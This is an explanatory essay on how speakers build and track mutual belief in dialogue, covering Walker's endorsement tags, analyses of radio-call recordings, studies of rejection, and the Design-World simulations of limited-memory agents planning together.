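$$F \subseteq B^p(F) \quad\text{and}\quad F \subseteq B^p(q)$$

The first condition means that whenever F happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. The second means that whenever F happens, everyone p-believes q. If we replace "p-believes" with "knows", F becomes a self-evident fact in Aumann's sense.

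In the simpler version of the electronic mail game, Ann sends Bob a single message on B days, and he does not reply. When the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has, and Ann gives its arrival a probability of 0.99. So whenever the message arrives, Ann and Bob have common 0.99-belief that it is a B day. The only uncertainty is whether the message arrived, and it is the same at every level of belief.

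The players can also use these probabilities to decide what to do. With the payoffs given earlier, choosing B on a B day is worthwhile if the probability that the other player also chooses B is above 0.6, so 0.99 is easily enough. In Rubinstein's original game, where the computers confirm every message, it can never be common p-belief that it is a B day for any p above about 0.497, because whoever sent the last message thinks there is only that probability that it arrived. This is below 0.6, so the players still can't coordinate on B, however many messages arrive.

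A tag such as "default" can't be compared with a number such as 0.6, so an agent's designer would have to decide in advance which tag is good enough for which risk, much as Cohen's programs require better evidence for some tasks than for others. For example, an agent might act on a default when it books a table but need linguistic evidence before it transfers money.

Common p-belief suggests that a single tag is reasonable when all the levels are supported by one event that everyone is very likely to notice. Walker's rules make it less clear that a reply is such an event. When Bob repeats "Shut tomorrow", Ann gets linguistic evidence that he heard her. But his repetition is a new remark, and until Ann takes her next turn, Bob has only a hypothesis that she heard it. So his belief that she knows he heard her is also a hypothesis.

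If we applied the weakest link rule across all the levels, the mutual belief that Bob heard would be a hypothesis. Ann's next turn would not fix this, because she would have only a hypothesis that Bob heard that turn. The latest remark always lacks a reply, as in the generals' problem.

Using a single tag avoids the regress by assuming that whatever either speaker says is open to both. Walker's 1992 model includes a separate assumption that the speakers are copresent, and any reply raises the evidence for it to "linguistic". The assumption is safe when people talk face to face but riskier on a bad telephone line.

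### When reasons conflict

People can have common reason to believe contradictory things, as with Nixon's pacifism, and they can use a ranking of evidence to decide which to act on. Suppose Ann and Bob arrive at a village shop on a Sunday. They both know that shops there usually close on Sundays, but they both see an "Open today" sign in the window. Walker's ranking places linguistic evidence, such as the sign, above defaults, such as the general rule about Sundays, so they should try the door.

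The same principle explains a change that Walker made to earlier models of dialogue. These often assumed that, by default, hearers believe what they are told and people keep their existing beliefs. Harry told Joe that there was no reason he shouldn't have an IRA for the previous year, and Joe answered, "Well but I thought they just started this year." Joe should now believe Harry according to the first rule, but still believe that IRAs have only just started according to the second. If both conclusions are defaults, neither takes priority over the other.

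In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, Walker demotes the first conclusion to a hypothesis until the hearer has replied. The default that Joe still holds his old belief then defeats the hypothesis that he has accepted Harry's statement, so Harry can tell that Joe is rejecting it. Implied rejections work the same way. The order of the steps matters because if Ann raised every assumption to default as soon as Bob began to speak, and only then considered what he had said, many of his objections would come too late to defeat those assumptions.

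A three-level ranking still leaves many ties. For instance, the two generalisations about Nixon are both defaults. Galliers's agents could then ask which conclusion fits better with their other beliefs and which requires less change, but they too may end up undecided.

People also need to expect one another to rank evidence the same way. The automated librarian treated a message as weak although the user had sent it as strong, so the two could draw opposite conclusions from it. A ranking is therefore one of the inductive standards that Lewis assumed people have reason to think they share. If Bob has often found the shop locked with the "Open today" sign still in the window, he will trust the general rule about Sundays over the sign. Unless Ann knows this, she will expect him to follow her to the door.

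## What recorded conversations show about acceptance and rejection

Walker developed her tags to explain recordings of *Speaking of Your Money*, the Philadelphia radio show on which Harry advised Joe and Jane. Julia Hirschberg and Martha Pollack taped and transcribed five hours of live broadcasts, containing 55 calls, each 23 to 100 turns long.

Walker reports in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* that about 12 per cent of the recorded utterances are redundant, meaning that someone had already said the same thing or that it followed from what someone had said. In one call, Ray asks whether he can claim his elderly mother, who lives with him, as a dependant, or whether her income from a certificate of deposit rules her out. Harry says that it does. Ray repeats, "It does," and Harry confirms, "Yup, that knocks her out."

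### What automatic acceptance leaves out

In early dialogue models, Ray and Harry would have no reason to make those last two remarks. In Allen and Perrault's 1980 model, for example, telling someone a fact makes them know it. So once Harry has answered, Ray knows the answer, and neither needs to say more.

Perrault (1990), in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*, treats acceptance as a default instead. If i tells j that p, then j comes to believe p unless something speaks against it, such as j's already believing the opposite. In Walker's shortened version, with a double arrow for a default, the rule is:

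$$\mathrm{Say}_{i,j}(p) \Rightarrow B_j(p)$$

This allows for disagreement but still doesn't explain Ray's repetition. Ray rang to ask a question and had no contrary belief, so the default already implies that he accepts the answer. Walker points out that callers often repeat Harry's answers in this situation. In her model, Harry's remark is only a hypothesis until Ray responds, so the repetition isn't redundant.

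Walker found no link between redundant remarks and long pauses or hesitations, which counts against the simpler explanation that people repeat things to fill time while they think. Harry may also have restated points for the radio audience. That could explain "that knocks her out", but it is less likely to explain Ray's "It does".

Walker's explanation is incomplete too. She treats a repetition as evidence that the hearer heard correctly, but the line was clear and she found no caller who had misheard Harry. Repetitions can also invite the other person to say more. When Harry told one caller to put some money into a two-and-a-half-year certificate, she repeated the instruction and began a question. He interrupted to say that she should get over 15 per cent, as if she had asked him for a reason.

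The 12 per cent figure therefore counts against automatic acceptance, but it doesn't establish that people repeat things in order to strengthen mutual beliefs.

### Where people repeat, and how it sounds

In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, Walker sorts the redundant utterances by whether they came directly after the other speaker's turn.

| Position | Repetitions | Paraphrases | Inferences | Total |
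|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly after the other speaker's turn | 54 | 15 | 24 | 93 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 43 | 32 | 81 |
| Total | 60 | 58 | 56 | 174 |

Walker says she collected 184 redundant utterances, ten more than the table contains. The missing ten may be remarks that spelled out an implicature or a presupposition, which she classed separately.

Nine in ten repetitions came directly after the other speaker's turn, but only about a quarter of paraphrases did. People often paraphrase themselves, as when Harry said, "But separate it. I don't want it all in one."

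A repetition in this position may still be a question. When Harry told a caller named Ruth to put 15 thousand dollars into a certificate, she asked, "The full 15 in a 2 and a half?" He confirmed it, and she refused, saying, "Gee. Not at my age." Walker therefore looked at the pitch on which each utterance ended. She reports it for 67 of the 93 utterances: 24 ended high, 28 in the middle and 15 low. She treats the high endings, more than a third of the 67, as queries and the rest as acceptances.

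Leaving out utterances that ended at a high pitch, 28 of the 43 that came directly after the other speaker's turn ended at a middle pitch (65 per cent), compared with 22 of the 54 elsewhere (41 per cent; chi-square 5.695, p < .02). Speakers tend to use a middle ending for information that is old or predictable. When Harry told Jane to take her money, he stressed "take" and ended low. Jane's "Take the money" fell in steps and ended at a middle pitch.

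Walker suggests that a listener could recognise about half of these acceptances from the final pitch alone. But other utterances often ended on a middle pitch too, so the listener would also need to notice where the utterance came in the conversation.

Position matters because people seem to expect a reaction directly after a speaker's turn. Of the 27 redundant utterances that ended high, 24 came in this position. Speakers marked the other three as out of place. Harry, for example, began one with "Oh hang in there my friend" when he went back to something a caller had said earlier.

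This expectation supports Walker's view that the lack of an objection is evidence of acceptance. But the transcripts cannot show how strong this evidence is, because a caller who kept quiet about her doubts sounds just like one who was convinced. Knowing what the callers later did with their money would help tell them apart.

### Inferences that people said aloud

Walker also used the calls to test her idea that people draw conclusions from premises that are currently salient. She counted a premise as salient if it came from the last two turns. Of the 32 stated inferences, 24 (75 per cent) had salient premises, while 43 of the 82 paraphrases (52 per cent) restated something salient. The difference is statistically significant (p < .05). Walker saw no other reason to expect a difference, since inferences and paraphrases both follow from what someone has already said.

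However, these totals don't match the earlier table, which has 56 inferences and 58 paraphrases. Both pairs add up to 114, so Walker seems to have moved 24 utterances from one class to the other. If we move them back and assume they had salient sources about as often as the other paraphrases, then 37 of 56 inferences (66 per cent) had salient sources, against 30 of 58 paraphrases (52 per cent). Chi-square falls from 4.835 to about 2.4, which is no longer significant.

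The result may therefore depend on where Walker drew the line between the two classes, and the line is not obvious. For instance, Harry's yearly figure for Jane's annuity could count as an inference or as a restatement of the same amount. The recordings also contain only the inferences that people stated, and people may draw many others from older premises without mentioning them.

### Understanding without agreeing

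A caller who says "I see" may have understood Harry without believing him. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) concentrates on understanding. Clark and Schaefer use the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of British conversations that researchers secretly recorded in and around universities. On their account, a remark becomes part of the common ground only when speaker and hearer mutually believe that the hearer has understood it well enough for current purposes.

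They divide each contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the hearer to consider. In the acceptance phase, the hearer gives evidence of having understood it. "Acceptance" here concerns understanding, so a hearer can accept what the speaker said while disagreeing with it.

In one of their examples, a man asks how much Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday." The answer shows that he took the question to be about time off. If he had named a sum of money, the first man would have known that the question had been misunderstood.

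Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a hearer can give, from weakest to strongest:

1. continuing to pay attention
2. starting a relevant next contribution
3. acknowledging the remark, for example with "uh huh"
4. demonstrating what one has understood, for example with a paraphrase
5. repeating all or part of the remark word for word

Walker ranks the last two differently, since in her model a paraphrase supports more assumptions than a repetition. Each ranking suits a different risk. If someone reads out a catalogue number, the hearer should repeat it, because every character matters. If the words are clear but could mean several things, a paraphrase is more useful. This supports using Walker's separate tags for hearing and meaning rather than a single scale.

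Evidence from the next turn can also mislead. In another London-Lund conversation, a speaker asks who "evaluates the property", and the hearer names the building society's surveyor. The answer is relevant, but the questioner meant to ask who decides the selling price. Walker's defaults allow for such cases.

Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before, so that not every reply needs a reply of its own. In their example, one speaker gives a book number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. The first says "yes", and the second accepts this by moving on to thank him. David Traum, who builds computational models of dialogue, doubts that acceptances need accepting. He hypothesizes that no utterance needs an acknowledgement just because it responds to an earlier one. Both proposals explain why the exchange stops, but under either one, the other person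 might not have heard the final "yes".

How much evidence people give depends partly on the medium. Clark and Schaefer cite Anna-Brita Stenström's analysis of the same corpus, in which speakers explicitly acknowledged 36 per cent of answers face to face and 50 per cent on the telephone. People who can see each other may nod instead, but the transcripts don't record gestures or eye contact.

Walker objects that the phrase "sufficient for current purposes" doesn't predict when a person will repeat something. The criticism is partly fair. Clark and Schaefer expect people to need more evidence when a remark is complicated or a mistake would matter, but this is too general to predict Ray's "It does".

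### A rejection that contradicts nothing

Walker found 31 rejections in the 55 calls, 19 of assertions and 12 of proposals. Some were indirect. Callers cited another authority against Harry three times: a local bank, the managers of a money market fund and the tax authorities. When Harry told another caller to cash in some insurance policies, she answered, "I was considering borrowing the money." Harry had to assume that she still wanted to borrow it to see that she was rejecting his proposal.

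The hardest case for existing theories was an exchange about pajamas. One speaker, whom we can call Ann, said, "We bought these pajamas in New Orleans for me." The other, Bob, replied, "We bought these pajamas in New Orleans." Bob's statement follows from Ann's, so the two cannot contradict each other, yet he clearly means that the pajamas were not for her.

A speaker who makes a weaker statement than they could have made suggests that they don't believe the stronger one. Linguists call this suggestion a *scalar implicature*. For example, "Kim ate some of the cookies" suggests that Kim didn't eat them all. But the suggestion is only a default, and earlier statements can cancel it. If everyone already accepts that Kim ate all the cookies, nobody who hears "some" will conclude that a few are left.

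Let p be Ann's whole statement and q the part that Bob repeats. Perrault's rule leads to the wrong reading:

1. Ann says p, so by default Bob believes it, and p becomes part of the common ground.
2. Bob says q, which would normally suggest that he doesn't believe p.
3. This suggestion conflicts with the common ground, which cancels it.

Bob then appears to be agreeing with Ann. In Walker's model, the tags prevent this:

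1. Ann says p. There is linguistic evidence that *she* believes it, but it is only a hypothesis that Bob accepts it.
2. Bob says q, which is linguistic evidence that he believes q.
3. By implicature, he doesn't believe p. This conclusion is a default.
4. A default defeats a hypothesis, so Ann concludes that Bob has not accepted p.
5. Bob's own statement, q, enters the common ground as a hypothesis until Ann replies.

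Appelt and Konolige (1988) had already discussed an earlier version of Perrault's theory in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory For Reasoning About Speech Acts*. They argued that a theory of how people revise their beliefs must include a way to rank one default above another. Walker's endorsements are a simple way to do so.

Walker's full analysis also adds the falsity of p to the common ground as a default, although Ann presumably still thinks the pajamas are hers. She has not yet answered Bob's implied denial, so by Walker's own reasoning it should begin as a hypothesis. In Stalnaker's account, rejecting an assertion leaves the common ground unchanged.

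Treating q as only a hypothesis seems too cautious, because Ann's own statement implies it. Walker acknowledges this second problem and suggests either limiting the implicature to "for you" or giving the program a way to detect that Ann has already said as much as Bob has.

A partial repetition sometimes signals agreement instead of rejection. If Ann says that Sue's house is on Chestnut Street and Bob replies "on Chestnut Street", he accepts what she said. Walker's explanation is that Bob repeats the part that Ann stressed. In the pajamas exchange, when he rejects what she said, he leaves out the stressed part, "for me". Had Ann said, "We bought me these pajamas in New Orleans", the stress would naturally fall on the city, and Bob's reply would sound odd as a rejection.

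### What later recordings add

Walker worked from a small corpus and classified the utterances alone. The pajamas exchange really took place, but Schlöder and Fernández (2015) note in *Pragmatic Rejection* that she reported no rejections by implicature from her radio data. They searched recordings of meetings, telephone calls and everyday British speech, and found 59 rejections that were logically consistent with the remark they rejected. Of these, 33 worked by implicature, as Bob's did.

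They then asked people to read the exchanges and judge whether the second speaker meant to agree. Overall, 47 per cent of the judgements were that the speaker disagreed. The figure was 17 per cent for the five replies that, like Bob's, left out part of a joint claim, and zero for two replies that were merely more general, such as answering a warning about a burning steak with "something's bloody burning".

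These readers couldn't hear stress or pitch, and the researchers had removed words like "yeah" and "no". Walker's explanation relies on stress, so the low figures don't refute it. But they suggest that people find some agreement in such replies. Bob agrees with Ann about New Orleans and disagrees only about whom the pajamas were for, so a model that treats her statement as either accepted or rejected misses this partial agreement.

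Schlöder and Fernández also explain the rejection without using endorsements. After Ann has spoken, Bob's reply adds nothing, so a listener considers what it would have conveyed if he had said it *instead* of her remark. Let c be the possibilities that were open before Ann spoke, and c[p] those that remain after someone says p. If q adds nothing after p, then q rejects p when it would have left more possibilities open:

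$$c[q] \supsetneq c[p]$$

Suppose the pajamas came either from New Orleans or from elsewhere, and were either for Ann or for someone else. That gives four possibilities. Ann's statement leaves one of them, but Bob's leaves two, so he has declined to commit to everything she said. "On Chestnut Street", however, is short for Ann's whole sentence and leaves the same possibilities, so it counts as acceptance.

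Their account is simpler than Walker's for this purpose, so the pajamas exchange shows that a model shouldn't treat an assertion as accepted before the reply, but not that it needs graded beliefs. However, their account doesn't distinguish an "uh huh" from a paraphrase, or help Ann decide which assumption to check when something goes wrong.

A larger study addresses the problem of relying on one coder. In *How to Reject What in Dialogue*, Schlöder and Fernández (2019) randomly sampled 400 of 929 utterances that earlier annotators had marked as rejections. They set aside 48 that were unclear or not rejections. Of the remaining 352, 173 contradicted what they rejected and 145 worked by implicature. The second category was broad and included counterevidence and negative comments such as "That's a little weird."

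Two experts classified the first 99 utterances separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.35 on *what* each utterance rejected and 0.56 on *how*. After they discussed their differences and improved the instructions, they reached 0.68 and 0.76 on another 50. One of them then classified the remaining 251 alone. Since even experts disagreed so much at first, we should be careful with Walker's finer categories. Her main claim, that a reply can reject a remark without contradicting it, has much better support.

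The same simple reply can accept one remark and reject another. "Yes it is" accepts the remark that something is an original idea, but rejects the remark that the shape of a banana isn't handy. Schlöder and Fernandez found in *The Role of Polarity in Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue* that comparing whether a remark and its reply were positively or negatively worded greatly helped to tell acceptances from rejections.

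### Beliefs or public commitments?

Some theorists describe conversation in terms of speakers' *commitments* instead of their beliefs. A speaker's commitments are what they have publicly undertaken to stand by. In *Aligning intentions*, Schloeder, Venant and Asher (2019) use commitments and intentions to explain what people do when they assert or reject something.

A speaker's commitments can differ from her beliefs when she tells different listeners different things. Suppose a politician tells farmers that a subsidy will continue and tells taxpayers that it will end. If each group infers that she believes what she told them, at least one group is wrong. But both are right about what she has committed herself to. Those commitments conflict whatever she believes, and each group can hold her to the one she made to them.

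This approach suits recorded conversations because it requires less guessing about what people are thinking. It can also be used to analyze longer disputes. In one call, Harry doubted a caller's claim about what a money market fund would do, and the caller rejected Harry's rejection by replying, "That's what they told me." Schloeder and colleagues explicitly cover such moves, whereas Walker's tags describe what happens to a single remark after one reply.

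But commitments don't remove the need for evidence about what the other person heard and understood. A caller on a bad line may say "okay" to advice he has misheard, and he and Harry will then disagree about what he has agreed to. Harry also needs to know more than Jane's commitments to predict whether she will take the lump sum. Her "Take the money" is better evidence of her intentions if she has something to lose by going back on her word, and a caller to a radio show usually doesn't.

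## Simulated agents that plan together with limited memory

We can't tell from the radio recordings why Harry spelled out conclusions that Joe could have drawn, because nobody can inspect what Joe was keeping in mind. In a simulation, a researcher can set this in advance, so Walker built Design-World, a program in which two artificial agents discuss how to furnish a house. Walker and Jordan (1994) explain in *Design-World* that an experimenter can separately change how much the agents remember, how explicitly they speak and what the task requires.

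### Furnishing the house

The house has a study and a living room, each with space for four pieces of furniture. Each agent owns twelve pieces, each worth between 10 and 56 points. In *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* (Walker, 1994), the agents start with mutual beliefs about which pieces exist and what they are worth. An agent's beliefs about which pieces it owns, and their colours, are private.

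The agents take turns making proposals. In a sample conversation, Bill proposes putting a green rug in the study. Kim responds by proposing a green lamp, which counts as accepting the rug. Bill then proposes a green couch, but Kim suggests a purple one instead. Bill reminds her that the green couch is worth 56 points and proposes it again.

An agent rejects a proposal if it can think of a better option or believes the proposal can't be carried out, for instance because the owner has already used the piece. If it can't think of an alternative, it may accept the proposal without checking its value, assuming that any furniture is better than none.

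### A memory with a moving pointer

Walker adapted the agents' memory from Thomas Landauer's 1975 model. *Discourse and Deliberation* (Walker, 1994) describes the memory as a three-dimensional grid with 16 places along each side. A pointer moves through the grid at random, a short distance at a time, and the agent stores each new fact at the pointer's current location. To recall something, the agent searches outwards from the pointer up to a fixed radius. Facts within that radius are salient, and the agent can't reason with any others.

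Recent facts are usually easier to recall because the pointer hasn't moved far since the agent stored them. Repetition also helps, since an agent that hears a fact three times stores it in three places. But each new fact moves the pointer, which may leave older facts too far away to recall.

Walker and Rambow (1994), in *The Role of Cognitive Modeling in Achieving Communicative Intentions*, note that an agent with a radius of 1 can search only seven places, so it remembers just the last few things it heard. The main experiments, which Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, reports, compare three settings:

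- **Low memory:** a radius of 3 or 4, which covers at most 129 of the 4,096 places if we count distance in steps along the grid.
- **Middle memory:** a radius of 6 or 7, which covers at most 575 places.
- **High memory:** a radius of 11 or 16, which makes almost everything the agent knows salient.

With a radius of 7, Landauer's model matched people's performance at remembering whether a word had been on a list. Walker therefore assumes that people fall in the middle range, though she had no data on how people perform her planning tasks.

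The agents never erase memories. When they agree to put Bill's green rug in the study, he stores the fact that he no longer has it, but his older memories of having it remain. If he later recalls only the older memories, he may offer the rug again. Walker compares this to her own habit of believing there are eggs in the refrigerator when she used them the evening before.

### What counts as success

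Walker scores a conversation by the quality of the final plan minus the effort that both agents put into it:

$$\text{performance} = Q - (c_m M + c_i I + c_r R)$$

Here Q is the quality of the plan, and M, I and R are the total numbers of messages, inferences and memory retrievals. The experimenter sets the penalty for each, $c_m$, $c_i$ and $c_r$. When all three penalties are zero, agents with more memory make better plans. But with a penalty of just a thousandth of a point per retrieval, high-memory agents do about as well as middle-memory agents, because they search many more places.

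The tasks differ mainly in what the agents must share:

| Task | What the agents must share | Quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The intention to place each piece | The total value of the pieces, with a deduction for invalid steps |
| No mistakes | The intention to place each piece | As in the standard task, but zero if any step is invalid |
| Matching reasons | The intentions and the reasons for them | Zero if the agents' reasons differ |
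| Matched pairs | The intentions and the conclusion that two pieces match in colour | For each pair that both agents notice, the value of the two pieces plus 50 points |

A step is invalid if, for example, it uses the same rug twice. In the matched-pairs task, two purple pieces worth 50 and 40 points earn 140 points if both agents notice the match, and nothing if only one does. The two pieces must be in the same room in one version of the task and in different rooms in the other.

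People often cooperate without sharing reasons. Walker's example is a union and a company that agree on a shorter working week. The union wants more paid overtime, while the company wants lower insurance premiums. The agreement works for now, but if circumstances change, the two sides may want to revise it in different ways. The matching-reasons task represents situations where having different reasons would be a problem.

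Because the pointer moves at random, the same settings produce a different result each time. Walker therefore simulated 200 dialogues for each way of speaking at each memory setting, or 1,200 for each comparison. The baseline is a pair of agents that make bare proposals and rely on the hearer's memory for everything else.

The numbers below are her test statistics. They measure how clearly two averages differ, so a large value does not necessarily mean a large gain in points. A value above 3.88 is significant at the 5 per cent level, and one above 9.61 at the 0.2 per cent level.

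### Reminding a partner of the reason

One alternative to bare proposals is to state the value of a piece before proposing it. Bill would say that the green rug is worth 56 points and then suggest putting it in the study. Kim already knows the value, so the usual rule against telling people what they know would forbid the reminder. Walker obtained these results:

| Task and costs | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
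|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, everything free | 0.29, no effect | 2.79, no effect | 0.39, no effect |
| Standard, each message costs 10 | 7.69, harm | 0.12, no effect | 39.65, harm |
| Standard, retrieval is the main cost | 0.27, no effect | 86.43, benefit | 2.07, no clear effect |
| Matching reasons, everything free | 260.6, benefit | 195.5, benefit | 4.48, benefit |
| Matching reasons, each message costs 10 | 246.4, benefit | 242.7, benefit | 7.56, harm |

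Walker had expected low-memory agents to benefit from reminders even in the standard task. She attributes the result to reminders pushing other facts out of reach. An agent with very little memory is better off remembering what furniture it has than comparing the values of a few pieces.

In her 1994 experiments, reminders made agents with a radius of 3, 4 or 5 perform worse when retrieval had no penalty. Walker again attributes this to the loss of other facts, but each message carried a one-point penalty, so the extra messages may have contributed.

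When retrieval takes a lot of effort, a reminder saves the hearer a search. This benefit appeared at every radius from 3 upwards in the 1994 experiments, but in the later ones it was clear only for middle-memory agents. Because the two sets used different statistical tests and the later one grouped several radii together, it is uncertain how much high-memory agents gain.

When each message carried a high point penalty, middle-memory agents that stated their reasons did no worse overall. This is also odd, because stating a reason doubles the number of messages in a proposal. At 10 points per message, agents lose at least 80 more points when proposing eight pieces. Perhaps the reminders spared them some rejections and counter-proposals, but Walker does not discuss this.

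The results are much clearer when the agents' reasons have to match. Both agents start out knowing every value, and each knows that the other does, but this mutual belief is not enough to make their reasons match. If Kim can't think of an alternative to Bill's rug, she may accept it without recalling its value, so the value is not her reason. Bill's reminder makes the value salient to her when she decides. Walker was surprised that reminders were worthwhile even with a 10-point penalty for each one.

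But the reminder has to be about the right fact. Walker also had one agent end the discussion of each piece by saying that they had agreed on it and that its owner no longer had it. In the matching-reasons task, this harmed agents with a radius of 1 or 3, because it made them forget the values they needed.

The same closing remark is useful when mistakes matter. In the no-mistakes task, with everything free, it clearly helped middle-memory (26.62) and high-memory agents (267.72), but the result for low-memory agents (3.64) fell just short of significance. In the standard task, it harmed low-memory agents (8.70), made no difference to middle-memory agents (0.439) and helped high-memory agents (171.71).

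Surprisingly, agents with the most memory benefited most from a reminder, because they can recall all their old memories of owning a rug, which may outnumber the single memory of having used it. The closing remark adds another up-to-date memory. This benefit depends heavily on how the agents settle conflicts between old and new beliefs, and Walker says it is unclear whether people behave the same way.

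### Drawing the same conclusion

The matched-pairs tasks test mutual inference most directly. To notice a match, an agent needs several facts to be salient at once: that the agents have agreed to place the first piece, where the second piece will go, that the colours are the same, and whether the rooms are the same. It also needs to recall what both pieces are worth. In the standard task, each inference needs only one such fact.

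Walker compared bare proposals with proposals preceded by a reminder of a premise. For example, before proposing a purple rug for the living room, an agent would remind its partner that they had agreed to put the purple couch in the study. The agent did not say that the rug and couch would match, so the partner still had to infer this.

| Task and costs | Low memory | Middle memory | High memory |
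|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, everything free | 4.47, benefit | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Two rooms, everything free | 21.94, benefit | 7.71, benefit | 38.85, benefit |
| Two rooms, each message costs 10 | 19.10, benefit | 3.94, benefit | 10.46, benefit |

The agents finish one room before starting the next. When the matching piece is in the same room, they have usually agreed on it recently, so only agents with very little memory need the reminder. When it is in the other room, they agreed on it earlier in the conversation and are more likely to have forgotten it.

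That explains why low-memory agents benefited, and perhaps middle-memory agents, but Walker did not expect agents that could recall almost everything to benefit as well. Her explanation is that they had too many possible matches to choose from. Suppose the study already contains a purple couch and a purple chair when Bill proposes a purple rug for the living room. Bill may be thinking of the couch while Kim thinks of the chair. Each has drawn a correct conclusion from facts they mutually believe, but the conclusions differ, so neither match scores. If Bill mentions the couch, Kim can tell which match he has in mind.

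If mutual belief were closed under inference, this could not happen, because both agents would notice both matches. The result illustrates why a designer should track mutual inference separately, even for agents that rarely forget anything. Walker suggests that a small working memory may even help people coordinate, since partners who can think of only a few facts at a time have fewer chances to draw different conclusions.

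The explanation is plausible, but Walker infers it from the scores. She does not report how often high-memory agents noticed different matches and how often one of them missed a match. Counting these cases separately in a simulation would provide stronger evidence than another comparison of averages.

### What was built in

Walker regards the matched-pairs results as strong support for her rule that people draw inferences in dialogue only from salient premises. But she programmed the agents to follow that rule, so it is unsurprising that they do better when someone repeats a premise they have forgotten. The experiments show that restating premises would be useful to people if they reason this way, but evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere.

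The experiments are more informative where the outcome was harder to predict. Walker found that reminders can make a forgetful agent worse off, and that agents with good memories benefit from hearing a premise again. Her rule alone does not imply these results. They came from combining it with a limited memory and a task, and two of them contradicted her expectations.

The agents in these experiments always made the simple inferences about what they no longer owned, so the closing remarks tested the value of reminding a partner of a conclusion more than the value of supplying one the partner had failed to draw. Walker's (1993) technical report *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue* describes simulations of agents with limited ability to infer. With the help of redundant remarks, these agents could perform as well as logically omniscient ones.

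The experiments provide much less evidence about endorsements. Tags are meant to help an agent choose between conflicting beliefs, but agents in Design-World chose by what they could retrieve from memory, and retrieval favours recent and frequently repeated facts. Walker also simplified the link between the form of an acceptance and the tag it produces.

Even a full set of tags would have made little difference in these conversations. Agents never mishear one another, and an agent that does not reject a proposal has always accepted it. The default inference from silence to acceptance is therefore always correct, and recording acceptance as something stronger than a default would change nothing. The agents also do not look for evidence of what their partners have inferred, so Walker could not test whether people state conclusions to show that they have drawn them.

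Walker reported her work on replies such as repetitions separately from these experiments. Her doctoral thesis, *Informational Redundancy and Resource Bounds in Dialogue* (Walker 1993), shares its title with the technical report and combines recorded conversations with simulations. According to its summary, the recordings support the claim that redundant remarks show an agent's freedom to accept or reject. The summary also says the simulations show that such remarks help when memory or inference is limited, or when the task is complex, is unforgiving or requires close agreement. None of these findings comes from comparing agents that rank their evidence with agents that don't.

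To test endorsements, we would need partners who sometimes mishear a proposal or don't voice their doubts. We could then compare agents that tag their beliefs with endorsements to agents that keep a single list of everything mutually believed. If the tags are useful, agents that use them should find the source of a misunderstanding sooner and give up fewer correct beliefs.

### Do the results apply outside the house?

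In a 1993 paper written with Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen, Steve Hanks warned against "experimentation in the small". Hanks argued that an experimenter who uses a simplified world must show that the results hold beyond the particular agent, world and problem, that the solution still works in a larger and more complex world, and that the findings help someone design a more realistic agent.

Walker replies that she varied features of almost any joint task, such as how many premises an inference needs, how much the partners must agree on and how much mistakes matter. Negotiating one step at a time is also part of many larger tasks. She adopted the agents' planning methods from earlier research, and the memory model had already reproduced several findings about human memory. She took the agents' ways of speaking from real conversations and found the same kinds of redundant remark in recordings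 of other tasks, including following a route on a map.

This is a good answer to the charge that Walker invented a problem to suit her solution, but it is weaker evidence that the results will transfer, because every version of the task used the same house, the same kind of memory and the same simple language. Walker and Rambow say there is evidence that the results do not depend on the domain. Walker, writing in the same year, is more cautious, saying that they may not depend on it but that "clearly more research is needed".

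The general lessons seem more likely to transfer than the numbers. For example, whether a reminder is worthwhile depends on the effort assigned to a message relative to the value of the furniture, and Walker chose both. But any partner with limited attention may lose track of one fact while listening to another, whatever the task.

Walker's partners also had the same memory limits, unlike a person and a computer. In pilot studies, she had agents list all their options before beginning each room. Listing options did not help partners with the same limits, because the list pushed other useful facts out of memory. It could help when only one agent's memory was limited, since that agent could pass on important facts before forgetting them.

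The agents also followed a fixed habit, such as stating a reason with every proposal, whether or not the hearer needed it. In *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving*, Jordan and Walker (1996) let agents decide when a reminder was worthwhile. Their simulations supported the idea that an agent should remind its partner only when doing so reduces their total effort, and that it can judge this by using its own attention as a model of its partner's. This shortcut is sensible for partners with similar memories, but a computer that can recall the whole conversation would learn little from its own memory about what a person has forgotten.

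## Experiments on how people track what is shared

Researchers cannot read people's memories as Walker could read her agents', so they infer what people track from their behavior. Some experiments test whether people treat common knowledge differently from a few levels of knowing what others know. Others test whether people treat a fact as either shared or not, or as shared to some degree.

### The butcher and the baker

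Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, had people choose between working alone for a certain profit and taking a risk with a partner. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* gives the sample as 1,033 people in four experiments. In one version, a baker can make dinner rolls for a small profit. She can earn more from hot dog buns, but only if the butcher makes hot dogs, which he will do only if the price is high enough. The baker learns the day's price in one of four ways:

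- **Private:** a messenger tells her, but not the butcher.
- **Second level:** the messenger tells them both, but the butcher doesn't know that she knows.
- **Third level:** the butcher also knows that she knows, but not that she knows he does.
- **Public:** a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

Kyle Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that roughly 15 per cent took the risk with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent, but its middle figure covers both the second and third levels.

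If people worked out their partner's position, their behaviour at those two levels should differ. At the second level, the baker faces a butcher who has only private knowledge, and few people in that position take the risk, so she should expect hot dogs only about 15 per cent of the time. At the third level, the butcher is in the second-level position, so the baker should expect hot dogs about half the time. If the two groups really did behave alike, the extra level made little difference, and the large increase came only with the loudspeaker. This pattern fits Lewis's account, since everyone can tell that everyone can hear the announcement.

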